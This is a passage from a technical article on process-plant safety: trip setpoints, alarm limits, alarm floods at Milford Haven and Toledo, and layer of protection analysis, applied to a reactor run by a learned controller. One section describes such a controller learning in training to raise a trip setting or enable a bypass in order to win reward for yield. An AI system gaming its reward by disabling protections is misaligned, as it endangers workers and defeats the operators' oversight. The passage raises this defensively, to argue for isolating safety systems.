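The analytical limit is 10 °C below the safety limit because the temperature rises by 10 °C during the response. The limiting trip setpoint is another 5 °C lower, to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose the 5 °C comes from four errors. The thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C in either direction, drift between tests may add or subtract 2 °C, and the test equipment may be wrong by 1 °C. These three errors are random and independent. The fourth is a bias, because heat leaking along the thermowell always makes the thermometer read low, by up to 2 °C.

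Independent errors seldom all reach their extremes in the same direction at once. The method therefore squares the random errors, adds the squares and takes the square root. A bias always acts in the same direction, so it goes on top in full:

U = √(2² + 2² + 1²) + 2 = 3 + 2 = 5 °C.

Adding all four errors directly would give 7 °C and a setting of 433 °C. The root-sum-of-squares gives an uncertainty 2 °C smaller, but it is valid only if the errors are independent. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for the small mPower reactor, first adds any random errors that share a cause. If warm weather affected both the thermometer's error and its drift, they would count as a single error of 4 °C. The uncertainty would then be √(4² + 1²) + 2, or about 6.1 °C.

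The range stated for each random error also has to be wide enough. The 2018 standard uses the 95/95 criterion, which requires 95% confidence that the range contains at least 95% of the errors. A range based on a few instruments has to be wider than one based on hundreds, because a small sample may be unrepresentative. Even when a range meets the criterion, up to one in forty errors may exceed it in the dangerous direction if the errors are symmetrical.

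#### Checking the setting later

The allowable value is used in periodic tests. A test of the example channel would reveal drift but not the thermometer's own error or the heat leak, which together come to 4 °C. A setting found at or below 436 °C leaves at least 4 °C below the analytical limit to cover these two errors.

The NRC used to treat the allowable value as the main sign of a healthy instrument, but its 2021 guide uses the as-found tolerance, which is the most the setting should have changed since the last test. In the example, drift and test equipment error combine to give a tolerance of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 °C. If a technician finds the setting at 431 °C, the trip would act early, which is safe for the vessel. But the setting has changed by 4 °C, which is more than the tolerance, so the instrument may be failing.

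Normal drift of 2.2 °C could also move a 435 °C setting past the allowable value. To prevent this, Babcock & Wilcox adds a margin at least as large as the as-found tolerance, which would put the setting near 433 °C. The example uses 435 °C for simplicity.

There was also a dispute about how to estimate drift over long intervals. A supplier may promise drift of no more than 0.25% of the instrument's range in six months, while the plant tests the instrument every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four six-month periods gives 1%, while combining it by root-sum-of-squares gives 0.5%. The standard advises using larger estimates for the margin and smaller ones for the test, so an engineer could use 1% to choose the trip setting and 0.5% to decide whether the instrument has drifted suspiciously far.

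Process plants do not have to go into this much detail, and for a reactor the effort may be better spent elsewhere. In the example, changing how the errors are combined moves the setting by about 2 °C, while doubling the assumed rate of rise moves it by 10 °C. The calculation also covers only the instrument's own errors, and even a perfectly accurate thermometer at the outlet gives no warning of a hot spot in the middle of the bed.

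### The cost of tripping too early

Adding a little extra margin at every step leaves more room below the hazard but less between the normal temperature and the trip, where the alarm also has to fit. A common rule of thumb is that a SIF should respond within half the time available between the trip setting and the hazard. In the example, this requires 10 minutes, or 20 °C, instead of 5 minutes. If engineers also add the measurement errors directly, the setting becomes 450 − 20 − 7 = 423 °C, which is 33 °C above the normal temperature instead of 45 °C.

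Dearden calls the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary because it does not depend on how long the equipment will be in service or whether it is likely to foul. Over ten years, the rule allows for a response that slows by about 7% a year, which he finds disconcertingly high for a sound design. He suggests 2% a year as a starting point for clean equipment. Marszal also rejects the rule and asks only that the SIF respond in less time than the MERT.

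A setting that is too tight causes unnecessary shutdowns. Some are spurious, because an instrument error trips a healthy process. In others the temperature is high, but normal control would have brought it down in time. At the UK refinery that PTQ describes, a loss of steam could set off a cascade of shutdowns in other units.

Shutting down also means starting up again, which carries its own risks. The seven workers who died at Anacortes were bringing cleaned heat exchangers back into service. One accident can't establish how often startups cause harm, but it shows why an unnecessary trip should not count as harmless. Repeated unnecessary trips also give people a motive to bypass the trip system.

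#### A trip with a timer

The UK refinery found a way to avoid some of these shutdowns without giving up protection. Its new steam stations cool steam by spraying it with water from a high-pressure supply and a medium-pressure supply. The steam normally leaves at 230 °C and flows into older carbon steel pipes with a design temperature of 280 °C. An immediate trip at 280 °C would protect the pipes, but it would also shut the station down when only the high-pressure supply failed and the medium-pressure supply could take over.

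Fluor, the engineering contractor, simulated both failures. When only the high-pressure water failed and the control system did not respond, the steam reached 280 °C in 44 seconds, but the pipe wall took 6 minutes and 56 seconds. Fluor therefore proposed a trip at 280 °C with a 5-minute timer that stops if the steam cools. This left 72 seconds for the SIF to act, and PTQ puts its likely response at 15–60 seconds. A second setting, at 400 °C, trips the station at once. When all the spray water failed, the steam reached this setting after 3 minutes and 47 seconds, 79 seconds before the pipe wall reached its limit.

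The timer works there because the wall heats up much more slowly than the steam. A timer would help the example reactor less, because its reaction keeps accelerating during any delay. Even at a steady 2 °C per minute, a 5-minute timer would require a trip setting another 10 °C lower, at 425 °C.

### Assuming that the controller has failed

Fluor's timer gives the control system a chance to recover, but the calculation does not assume that it will. One design rule was that SIFs must work with "no credit taken for favourable control action". The same rule has to apply to a learned controller and to the software that constrains it.

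Suppose the heater valve, when fully open, can raise the outlet by 1.5 °C per minute and a richer feed can add 0.5 °C per minute, which together give the example's rate of 2 °C per minute. Suppose also that a clamp in the BPCS limits how fast the controller may raise its setpoint, so that the controller can add only 0.5 °C per minute. An engineer who trusted the clamp would use a total of 1 °C per minute and set the trip at 450 − 5 − 5 = 440 °C. If the clamp then failed and the heater valve opened fully during a richer feed, with the thermometer reading 5 °C low, the SIF would act at a true 445 °C and the outlet would peak at 455 °C.

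A clamp can fail without any hardware breaking. Someone may widen it during a start-up and forget to restore it, or a software update may remove it. Marszal points out that companies generally don't apply formal change procedures to basic control loops, so such a change could go unreviewed. The trip calculation therefore has to base the heater's rate on what the valve and heater can physically do.

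Past records are a poor source for this number. If the controller has worked well for three years, its logs contain few fast rises, and those few occurred while it was working. The simulator used for training may be a better source, provided engineers replace the controller with the worst action the equipment allows.

A learned controller also makes it harder to justify the common assumption that a control failure and an unusual feed will not coincide. If the controller was trained on ordinary feeds, an unusual feed may itself cause it to behave badly. The rich feed would then cause both the extra heat and the wrong response to it, so it is safer to add the two rates, as the example does.

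### Keeping trip settings and bypasses out of reach

A calculated trip setting cannot be relied on if the controller can change it. A learned controller must not be able to change a trip setting, switch on a bypass or reset a SIF. Otherwise a single fault could both raise the temperature and disable the protection against it.

Training is another reason to keep the trip setting and bypass out of the controller's reach. A controller that earns reward for yield and loses it for every shutdown would score better with a higher trip setting or an active bypass. If it could make either change, it could learn to do so in training without any understanding of what the trip is for. Removing the controller's connection to the trip prevents this, while a penalty for tampering would only discourage it.

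The learned controller may be connected to the SIS indirectly. It might write to a point in the BPCS that an operator's screen also uses to request a maintenance bypass, or it might run on a computer that can reach the SIS engineering software. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the SIS. Kenexis explains that this requirement was not in the 2003 edition and that it covers deliberate attacks. The assessment should include the controller, its server and any remote access for its supplier, because an intruder who took over the controller would have all of its routes to the SIS.

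Data can safely flow from the safety system to the BPCS if the link physically or logically blocks writing back. The BPCS needs a signal when technicians have bypassed a SIF for testing, because the 435 °C trip gives no protection during that time. A sensible response to that signal would be to switch the reactor to conventional control until the test is over.

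## Alarm limits and the time an operator needs

The trip at 435 °C protects the example reactor, but every trip means a shutdown and a restart. The alarm gives the operator a chance to correct the fault first. Its limit has to be far enough below the trip setting for the operator to notice the alarm, find out what is wrong and make a correction that takes effect before the reactor trips.

### What counts as an alarm

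Two closely related standards cover alarms in process plants. ISA published the first, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). IEC adapted the 2009 text into an international standard, IEC 62682. Its second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), makes minor changes based on ISA's 2016 text. The 2016 and 2022 editions are still current at the end of 2026. ISA's committee was starting another revision in December 2022, but the new standards ISA has announced since then do not include one.

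Under ISA-18.2, a signal counts as an alarm only if something is wrong with the equipment or the process and the operator has to act on it in time. This definition excludes many of the messages on a control-room screen. A message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, because nothing is wrong. A fault the operator can do nothing about is not an alarm either.

The example reactor's standard IOW limit, a 24-hour average of 400 °C, fails the test because engineers have days to respond to a breach. They still need to be told about it, and ISA covers such cases separately in its *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), which deals with alerts, prompts and notices for people other than operators.

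### Rationalization

Rationalization is the review in which a plant decides which alarms it needs. According to *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a paper by the safety consultancy exida, the team typically includes a process engineer, a controls engineer and experienced operators, with a safety engineer where necessary. They check each proposed alarm against the plant's alarm philosophy, a document that sets out the criteria for an alarm. For each alarm they keep, they record the cause, the consequence, the operator's response and the time allowed. The table shows what the record for the example reactor might contain.

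| Item | Entry for high outlet temperature |
|---|---|
| Possible causes | Richer feed, low flow, heater valve stuck open, learned controller writing too high a setpoint |
| Consequence if nobody responds | The SIF shuts the reactor down at 435 °C |
| Operator's response | Switch to conventional control, find the cause and reduce the flow of reactant |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes |
| Alarm limit | 410 °C |
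| Priority | High |

The limit comes near the end because it follows from the entries above it. A team that put the alarm 10 °C above the normal temperature would not know whether the operator had a way to respond or enough time to do so. According to exida, a limit can be wrong because it is too close to the normal operating range or because it leaves too little time to respond.

### From the response time to 410 °C

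The IEC standard describes a timeline for each alarm. The process starts in its normal state, the alarm sounds, the operator acknowledges it and responds, and the process returns to normal. If the operator does nothing, the variable eventually reaches the consequence threshold, which in the example is the trip setting.

The operator has to detect the alarm, diagnose the cause and respond, and the process then takes time to react. The example allows 10 minutes in total, with illustrative figures for each stage. Detection takes 1 minute if the operator is at the screen and has few other alarms to deal with. Diagnosis takes 4 minutes, in which the operator compares the outlet temperature with the inlet temperature, the flow and the latest feed analysis. Cutting the reactant flow takes 1 minute. The outlet temperature then keeps rising for another 4 minutes, for the same reasons as after a trip.

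The calculation has the same form as the one for the trip:

T_alarm = T_trip − R × t − U = 435 − (2 × 10) − 5 = 410 °C,

where t is now the total response time after the alarm. All the numbers are illustrative.

The 5 °C of uncertainty covers only the thermometer that drives the alarm. The SIF has its own thermometer, which could read up to 3 °C high if its random errors are the same as in the trip calculation. If the alarm thermometer reads 5 °C low and the SIF thermometer reads 3 °C high, the alarm sounds at a true 415 °C and the trip acts at a true 432 °C. The operator then has 8.5 minutes instead of 10. The vessel is safe, but the plant may shut down while the operator is still correcting the fault.

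Assuming a constant rate has the opposite effect here from its effect on the trip. If the rate doubles every 11 °C and reaches 2 °C per minute only at 435 °C, the outlet takes about 20 minutes to rise from 415 °C to 435 °C, which is twice the time the formula gives the operator.

When a fault heats the outlet at 4 °C per minute, a 10-minute response puts the alarm limit at the normal 390 °C. The trip can handle up to 11 °C per minute, so between 4 and 11 °C per minute only the SIF acts in time. At the 40 °C per minute recorded at Tosco, the outlet would heat from 410 °C to 435 °C in under 40 seconds, which is less than the time allowed for detection alone.

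An extra alarm at the critical IOW limit of 440 °C would not help much either. The trip should already have acted by then, so the alarm would sound only if the trip had failed or was acting late. At 2 °C per minute, the outlet would then reach 450 °C in 5 minutes, which is half the time the operator needs.

### Deadband and delay

A measured temperature always fluctuates slightly. If the reading cycles between 409.5 °C and 410.5 °C every 20 seconds, a simple alarm set at 410 °C sounds 180 times an hour. Engineers call this a chattering alarm.

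ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024), a technical report on applying ISA-18.2, places the remedies after rationalization has set the limit and the priority. One remedy is a deadband, a gap between the values at which the alarm sounds and clears. With a deadband of 2 °C, the alarm sounds at 410 °C and clears at 408 °C, so the fluctuating reading would set it off only once.

The other remedy is a delay. With an on-delay of 30 seconds, the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed above 410 °C for 30 seconds, which filters out short spikes. But at 2 °C per minute, the outlet temperature rises another 1 °C during the delay, and the operator has half a minute less to respond. An off-delay keeps the alarm on for a set time after the reading has come back down, so, like a deadband, it doesn't shorten the time the operator has to respond.

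If the deadband is too wide, the process can settle between the alarm limit and the value at which the alarm clears, so the alarm stays on even though conditions are acceptable. exida calls this a stale alarm, and many engineers call it a standing alarm. Operators may come to accept it as normal. It also makes the next fault harder to notice, because an alarm that is already on does not sound again when the temperature rises again.

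### Alarm floods

A single fault can set off many alarms. A failed pump, for example, soon affects flows, levels and temperatures in several vessels. Most guidance defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days.

CSB (2024) quotes figures from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) on alarm rates after a major upset. EEMUA, whose guide to alarm systems dates back to 1999, considers 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes hard to cope with, and it expects operators to give up using the alarm system when there are more than 100.

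The best-known alarm flood occurred at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales in July 1994. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, and the upset spread to other units. A valve at the outlet of one column stayed shut, so the column filled with liquid. The liquid passed through a relief valve into the flare knock-out drum, which is meant to catch small amounts of liquid before gas reaches the flare. The drum overfilled, its outlet pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

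The drum had a high-level alarm, but the operators did not respond to it. They had received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also found that the control system showed the shut valve as open and that the screens gave no overview of the process. With fewer alarms, the operators might have noticed the drum filling, but they would still have had to work out that the valve position on the screen was wrong.

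#### The BP-Husky fire

A similar flood of alarms preceded a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. At 5:41 p.m. an operator trying to lower the level in an overfull drum opened a valve that sent naphtha to a gas plant, where it overflowed into a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers. That second drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but the control room did not radio the operators outside until 6:17 p.m. In those seven minutes the same console received 55 alarms. The drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but CSB notes that priorities may not help an overwhelmed operator.

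A 7-minute delay in the example reactor would leave 3 of the 10 minutes, less than the process alone needs to respond.

The response was a problem as well as the delay. The refinery had no written instructions for a high level in this drum. The outside operators drained it, as they usually did, and naphtha reached the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., and two of the operators died. Closing the naphtha valve would have stopped the flow at its source, as operators had done during a smaller overflow in 2019. Alarm rationalization is supposed to settle and record the response to each alarm in advance, but an operator receiving an alarm every few seconds may have no time to look it up.

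By then, the alarm flood had lasted nearly 12 hours and included 3,712 alarms. The refinery's average alarm rates had been of little use for predicting it. The console received 9.5 alarms an hour on 19 September and 254.5 an hour on 20 September.

#### Targets for a single flood

CSB found a weakness in the 1% target. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target and still have a seven-hour flood on one operator's shift every month. ISA-18.2 advises plants to analyse the number of floods and each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate, but sets no targets for these measures.

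In June 2024 CSB therefore recommended that ISA add targets for all four, or at least for the peak rate. ISA replied that it intended to do so and supplied a plan and a timetable. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) lists the reply as acceptable and the recommendation as still open. Until ISA publishes a new edition, plants have to take such targets from other sources, such as EEMUA or the ASM Consortium, an industry group that studies abnormal situations. The Consortium calls for an assessment whenever the peak exceeds 50 alarms in 10 minutes.

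The refinery changed its own practice sooner. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on the refinery's response, its owner now reviews alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and follows up whenever a console receives more than a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. CSB closed that recommendation in December 2024.

A learned controller can add to an alarm flood when it disconnects. One of the Toledo operators recalled that almost everything was in manual by the evening and alarms were still coming in. If a controller that writes 20 setpoints disconnects from all of them during an upset and each loop raises its own alarm, those alarms alone exceed the flood threshold. A single alarm for the whole disconnection would give the operator the same information.

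### When the instrument fails

At Milford Haven and Toledo the important alarm sounded among too many others. At Texas City and Buncefield it did not sound at all.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were starting up a unit after a month of maintenance when they overfilled a distillation tower. Hydrocarbons escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The tower's level instrument had shown the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to activate. According to exida, the refinery began the start-up even though staff had already reported the level instrument as faulty. Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have revealed the problem, but the control screen did not make the imbalance clear.

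The failure at the Buncefield oil depot in England, also in 2005, was similar. The level gauge on a fuel tank failed, so the alarm that depended on it did not sound as the tank filled. An independent switch higher up should have sounded a second alarm and shut off the incoming fuel, but it also failed. The overflow and fire caused losses of about £1 billion.

Working instruments would have helped at both sites, as would checking one measurement against another, but fewer alarms would not have. The Toledo refinery added such a check after its fire. The fuel gas drum has two level instruments that work on different principles, and their readings differ when the liquid is hydrocarbon instead of the usual water mixture. A new alarm sounds when the difference exceeds 10%.

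The example reactor needs a similar check, because a learned controller can respond to a faulty reading by raising the real temperature. Suppose the controller and the alarm share a thermometer that slowly drifts until it reads 25 °C low. The controller keeps the reading at 390 °C by heating the feed, and the true outlet temperature climbs to 415 °C. The alarm does not sound because it uses the same reading. A separate thermometer for the alarm would avoid this. Comparing the controller's thermometer with the SIF's would also reveal the drift, unless the two had drifted together.

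### A controller that runs against the limit

If a hotter reactor makes more product, a learned controller may settle just below the alarm limit. Suppose it aims for an outlet temperature of 408 °C for a few hours while the 24-hour average is still below its limit. Ordinary fluctuations of 3 °C will then repeatedly push the outlet above the 410 °C alarm limit.

Nothing has failed, and the operator has nothing to correct. The alarm limit is right, but the alarm has become a nuisance because the normal operating temperature has moved towards the limit. exida warns that operators may ignore an alarm that sounds too often, and this same alarm would also signal a real fault. The 2 °C deadband can make this worse. Once the alarm has sounded, it stays on until the outlet falls to 408 °C, so a real rise from 409 °C to the trip setting would not sound it again.

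Lowering the controller's target is a better solution than raising the alarm limit. The reduction should depend on how much the outlet temperature fluctuates. A limit of 415 °C would keep the alarm quiet, but it would leave the operator only 7.5 minutes, less than the response needs.

### A controller that hides a fault

A controller that compensates well causes the opposite problem, because the alarm may sound too late. When a fault begins to heat the reactor, the controller lowers the inlet temperature, which keeps the outlet at 390 °C. The fault can keep growing until the controller reaches the end of its range.

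Suppose a reactant valve is slowly failing open, and its effect on the outlet temperature doubles every 30 minutes. The clamp lets the controller lower the inlet setpoint by up to 20 °C, and each degree at the inlet moves the outlet by two degrees, so the controller can offset a rise of up to 40 °C at the outlet. If the fault adds 5 °C at first, the outlet stays at 390 °C for an hour and a half. It then begins to rise, and the alarm sounds 21 minutes later. The table compares this with a reactor whose inlet setpoint is fixed. Both cases assume that the alarm's thermometer reads 5 °C low and that there is no delay between inlet and outlet. The numbers are illustrative.

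| When the alarm sounds | Fixed inlet setpoint | Compensating controller |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise that the fault would cause on its own | 25 °C | 65 °C |
| Rate of rise at the outlet | 0.6 °C per minute | 1.5 °C per minute |
| Time until the trip | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Outlet cooling still available from the inlet setpoint | 40 °C | None |

Before the controller was installed, a rationalization team studying this fault would have expected the operator to have 25 minutes to respond. With the controller, the operator has less than half that time, and the easiest correction is already used up.

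The operator may also need more time. exida describes an "out-of-the-loop syndrome", in which automation leaves operators unsure what to do when it fails. An operator who has watched a steady 390 °C all afternoon has to work out both what is wrong with the plant and what the controller has been doing. If diagnosis takes 8 minutes instead of 4, the response takes 14 minutes and the reactor trips before the operator has finished.

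The 8 minutes is a guess, and the real figure would depend on the operator's training and on how clearly the screen shows the controller's actions. Any conventional loop that holds its variable at a setpoint also masks faults, but a learned controller may hide them for longer if it compensates more skilfully. It may also be harder to follow if it moves several variables at once, as the operators at ENEOS found.

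The fault still shows in the controller's actions, so engineers can monitor the inlet setpoint as well as the outlet temperature. In the example, a warning when the controller had used half its downward range would come 51 minutes before the high-temperature alarm. The warning needs a defined response, such as checking the feed and the reactant valve, or it will become another nuisance alarm. The setpoint also moves for ordinary reasons, such as a change of feed or an ageing catalyst. A more selective warning would compare the setpoint with the value the reactor normally needs for the same feed, flow and catalyst age.

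## Why a basic control system earns little credit in layer of protection analysis

The example reactor has an alarm at 410 °C and a trip at 435 °C, but an operator may miss the alarm and a shutdown valve may stick. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often all the safeguards would fail together. Companies use it mainly to decide whether they need a SIF and how reliable it must be.

Several chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and AIChE published the first textbook on it in 2001. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), which two of the textbook's main authors helped write, reviews how industry uses the method. It describes LOPA as a set of rigid rules that keep the arithmetic simple. The rules are especially strict about the basic process control system (BPCS).

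### One scenario at a time

Each LOPA covers one scenario, which runs from a single cause to a single consequence. The team estimates how many times a year the cause, or initiating event, occurs. It then multiplies this frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard:

f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Here f₀ is the frequency of the cause and f is the frequency of the accident. A safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so it makes the accident ten times rarer and has a risk reduction factor of 10.

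The team compares f with the highest frequency the company will tolerate for that consequence. Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* uses 10⁻⁵ per year for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁶ for one that kills several. In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, Beedle (2020) has seen companies use figures from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per year for a death on site, and thinks many choose the strictest because of a misunderstanding. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, but that figure covers everything that could kill a particular worker, while a LOPA target covers one event.

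In the example scenario, the heater loop fails and opens its valve fully. The outlet temperature passes 450 °C, the vessel bursts and one worker dies. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The heater loop fails dangerously | 0.1 per year |
| The operator fails to respond to the alarm in time | 0.1 |
| The SIF fails to act | 0.01 |
| Calculated frequency of the accident | 10⁻⁴ per year |
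| Tolerable frequency | 10⁻⁵ per year |

The calculated accident is ten times too frequent, so the team has to find another risk reduction factor of 10.

### What makes a safeguard an independent protection layer

Only independent protection layers (IPLs) may appear in the multiplication. According to Purdue University, an IPL must be designed for the specific hazard, must not depend on the cause of the accident or on any other IPL, must make the accident at least ten times rarer, and must leave records that somebody can check. Ed Marszal of Kenexis also lists security against tampering and a formal procedure for changes.

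These criteria exclude useful precautions such as training and preventive maintenance, which make failures rarer but do not stop an accident once something has failed. The operator and the SIS each count only once in a scenario. Bridges and colleagues extend the operator rule to the whole shift, because people who work together are likely to share a mistaken view of what is happening.

An IPL also includes everything around the device that could stop it from working. For a relief valve, that means the manual valves on either side, which workers close for maintenance. Several companies compared their records and found a PFD of 0.001–0.02 for the relief valves themselves. The chance that someone had left a manual valve closed was 0.01–0.04, even though tags marked those valves as sealed open. AIChE's later guidance therefore set the PFD of such a relief valve at 0.1 until a site proves a lower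 value.

The reactor's alarm only just qualifies for credit. Purdue's course calls for about 20 minutes between the alarm and the hazard, and the outlet takes 20 minutes to rise from 410 °C to 450 °C at 2 °C per minute. The PFD of 0.1 also depends on operators responding correctly nine times in ten. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies test their instruments but not their operators' responses.

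### How often a control loop may be assumed to fail

The frequency of 0.1 per year for the heater loop comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511-1. The clause does not allow a team to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary BPCS. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is 0.088 failures per year, or about one every 11 years. Most companies round it to 0.1.

The limit matches the start of the scale for safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade the reliability of safety functions from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level lowers that range by a factor of ten. A control loop works all the time, so its level depends on how often it fails dangerously. In the first edition of the standard, IEC (2003) set SIL 1 for such functions at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous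 failures per hour. A team that assumed one dangerous failure in 50 years would therefore treat an ordinary loop as a SIL 1 loop, without the design work, testing and documentation that SIL 1 requires.

Engineers often object that their loops fail less than once every ten years, and Marszal agrees. He explains on the Kenexis podcast that at that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, or nearly one a month. Beedle questioned LOPA teams, looked at how often SIFs had actually had to act, and found that 0.1 per year was generally at the high end of the range. He also notes that many failures are slow drifts, which operators can notice and correct before they cause harm.

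Marszal and Beedle nevertheless both keep the number. Marszal points out that a company applies it to every loop without examining any of them, and that it has to cover human errors as well as broken hardware. People can change a loop without review or put it in manual without any formal procedure, and a loop in manual does not respond to an upset. Beedle's more practical reason is that a rate of 0.01 per year would bring in all the requirements of a SIL-rated control system.

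A plant's own records rarely justify a lower failure rate. Bridges and colleagues have found that staff may overlook failures in some parts of a loop, or leave out those that technicians repaired before any trouble occurred. Twenty years is also a short record for one loop, because a loop that fails once in ten years on average has a 14% chance (e⁻²) of running that long without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per year, a company would need about 300 years of failure-free operation. It could combine the records of many loops, but only if the loops were similar.

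Clause 8.2.2 sets only a lower limit on the assumed failure rate. A team may assume a higher rate, and may have to for a learned controller with a short record.

### The fired heater and its minimum-fire function

A basic process control system (BPCS) can also act as a safeguard, but clause 9.3.2 limits its risk reduction factor to 10. The first textbook on layer of protection analysis, from AIChE, gave a BPCS the equivalent probability of failure on demand, 0.1, and only if the BPCS had no part in the initiating event.

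A BPCS function does not get the full factor of 10 automatically. If it fails unnoticed λ times a year and technicians test it every T years, its average PFD is about λT/2. With 0.1 failures a year, testing every two years gives a PFD of 0.1, but testing every five years gives 0.25, a risk reduction factor of only 4.

Using a control loop often can reveal failures sooner. Beedle describes a pressure loop that operators use every six weeks to vent a vessel, so they would soon notice if it stopped working. He calculates a PFD of about 0.01, but a team still may not claim a PFD below 0.1. To claim a lower figure, the company would have to build and manage the BPCS to IEC 61511, which could be difficult for learned software. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 let companies choose a SIL 2 logic solver, the computer in a SIF, based on its previous use, but only if, among other conditions, the system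 did not use artificial intelligence.

Marszal's standard example of a basic process control system (BPCS) safeguard is the minimum-fire function on a fired heater, which heats a fluid as it flows through tubes in a firebox. If the heater tubes in a hydrocracker lose flow and burst, they may release hydrogen and toxic hydrogen sulfide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar), so a safety instrumented function (SIF) shuts off the fuel when flow is low.

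Restarting the heater takes a long time because workers have to purge the firebox and relight the burners. Some companies delay the SIF to avoid a restart. During the delay, the minimum-fire function turns the fuel valve down until only a small flame remains. This flame is too weak to damage the tubes but keeps the heater ready for the flow to return.

The BPCS may then have three roles in the same accident. Its flow loop may cause the low flow, it may sound an alarm when the tubes get hot, and it may reduce the firing. Clause 9.3.4 allows a team to count at most two of these roles.

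| Cause of the low flow | BPCS safeguards that count | Greatest combined risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The flow control loop fails | The alarm or minimum fire, but not both | 10 |
| A pump outside the BPCS fails | The alarm and minimum fire | 100 |

When the team analyzes a failure of the flow loop, it will usually have to credit the alarm rather than the minimum-fire function. That function normally uses the same flow meter as the loop. If the meter reads too high, the loop cuts the real flow, and the minimum-fire function does not act because it receives the same false reading.

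The 2003 edition limited the credit for a BPCS but did not limit the number of BPCS layers in a scenario. Marszal says the committee thought a limit of one function per scenario was too restrictive. Strict independence would have required that limit, because all the functions of a BPCS usually share some equipment.

### Can two layers share a processor?

Clause 9.3.5 requires each BPCS layer to be separate enough from the cause, and from any other BPCS layer, to achieve the risk reduction the team claims. It does not list which equipment must be separate, and experts disagree about whether that includes the central processor.

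Marszal accepts a shared processor if the two functions have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. He bases this on fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident and counts each shared component only once. He finds that two layers with a shared processor can reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but cannot reach 1,000 because of the shared parts.

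A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each layer has a PFD of 0.1, of which the shared processor contributes 0.002. The rest of each layer then has a PFD of about 0.098. Both layers fail if the processor fails or if their other parts all fail:

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.098² ≈ 0.012.

This is a risk reduction factor of about 86, which is close to 100. With a third layer on the same processor, the combined PFD is about 0.003 and the factor about 340, well short of 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the processor's PFD. If that were 0.02, two layers would give a factor of only about 38.

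Bridges and colleagues also require separate processor cards, so two BPCS layers may share only the backplane, the board the cards plug into. Beedle is closer to Marszal and thinks separate input and output cards provide reasonable independence. He argues that a failure of the whole BPCS would probably shut down most of the plant, including the feed that creates the hazard.

Beedle's argument works for a processor that stops, but it is weaker for one that keeps running with frozen or wrong values, because the plant may stay on line while the alarm does not work. A backup processor does not solve this problem. In most distributed control systems, the backup is a hot standby, which takes over only when the system detects a fault in the first processor. A note to clause 9.3.5 therefore says that a hot backup is not independent. In a redundant safety controller, by contrast, all the processors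 do the work all the time and compare their results.

The disagreement affects the result for the example reactor, where the failed heater loop and the alarm may share a processor. Marszal would accept the alarm as a layer if its other equipment were separate, which gives a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. If Bridges and colleagues' rule also applies between a cause and a layer, the alarm gets no credit. The frequency is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ per year, which is 100 times the target. A separate processor card for the alarm would satisfy both sides.

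Two loops that receive their setpoints from the same learned controller could not serve as backups for each other, even if they used separate cards, because a fault in the controller's software could affect both at once.

### Failures with a common cause

Clause 9.4 extends the same concern to every layer, including the SIF and any relief valve. The team has to consider whether the layers are independent, whether they work on different principles, how far apart the equipment is, and what could disable several layers at once.

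Marszal gives the example of two flow transmitters with separate connections to the same pipe. Both connections can plug because the same dirty fluid flows past them. A single switch that bypasses several safeguards is another shared cause of failure.

In the example reactor, the thermometers for the alarm and the SIF sit in the same hot stream, and the same technician may calibrate both. If the two layers are independent, they fail together once in 1,000 demands (0.1 × 0.01). If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the technician has calibrated both thermometers to read too low, the combined PFD roughly doubles, to 0.002. The relative effect is larger with a better SIF. If the SIF's PFD were 0.001, the same chance of a mistake would raise the combined PFD elevenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0011.

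Bridges and colleagues think many companies miss such errors because the usual SIL calculation covers only the instruments. It leaves out the chance that someone bypasses the SIF and forgets to restore it, or calibrates several sensors wrongly. They warn that a SIF with SIL 3 instruments may perform at SIL 1 in practice.

### A standard for low-integrity layers

Until recently, no standard covered how companies should manage the BPCS functions they credited in a LOPA. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, some plants relied on functions that were not tested regularly and had no controls on bypasses or changes.

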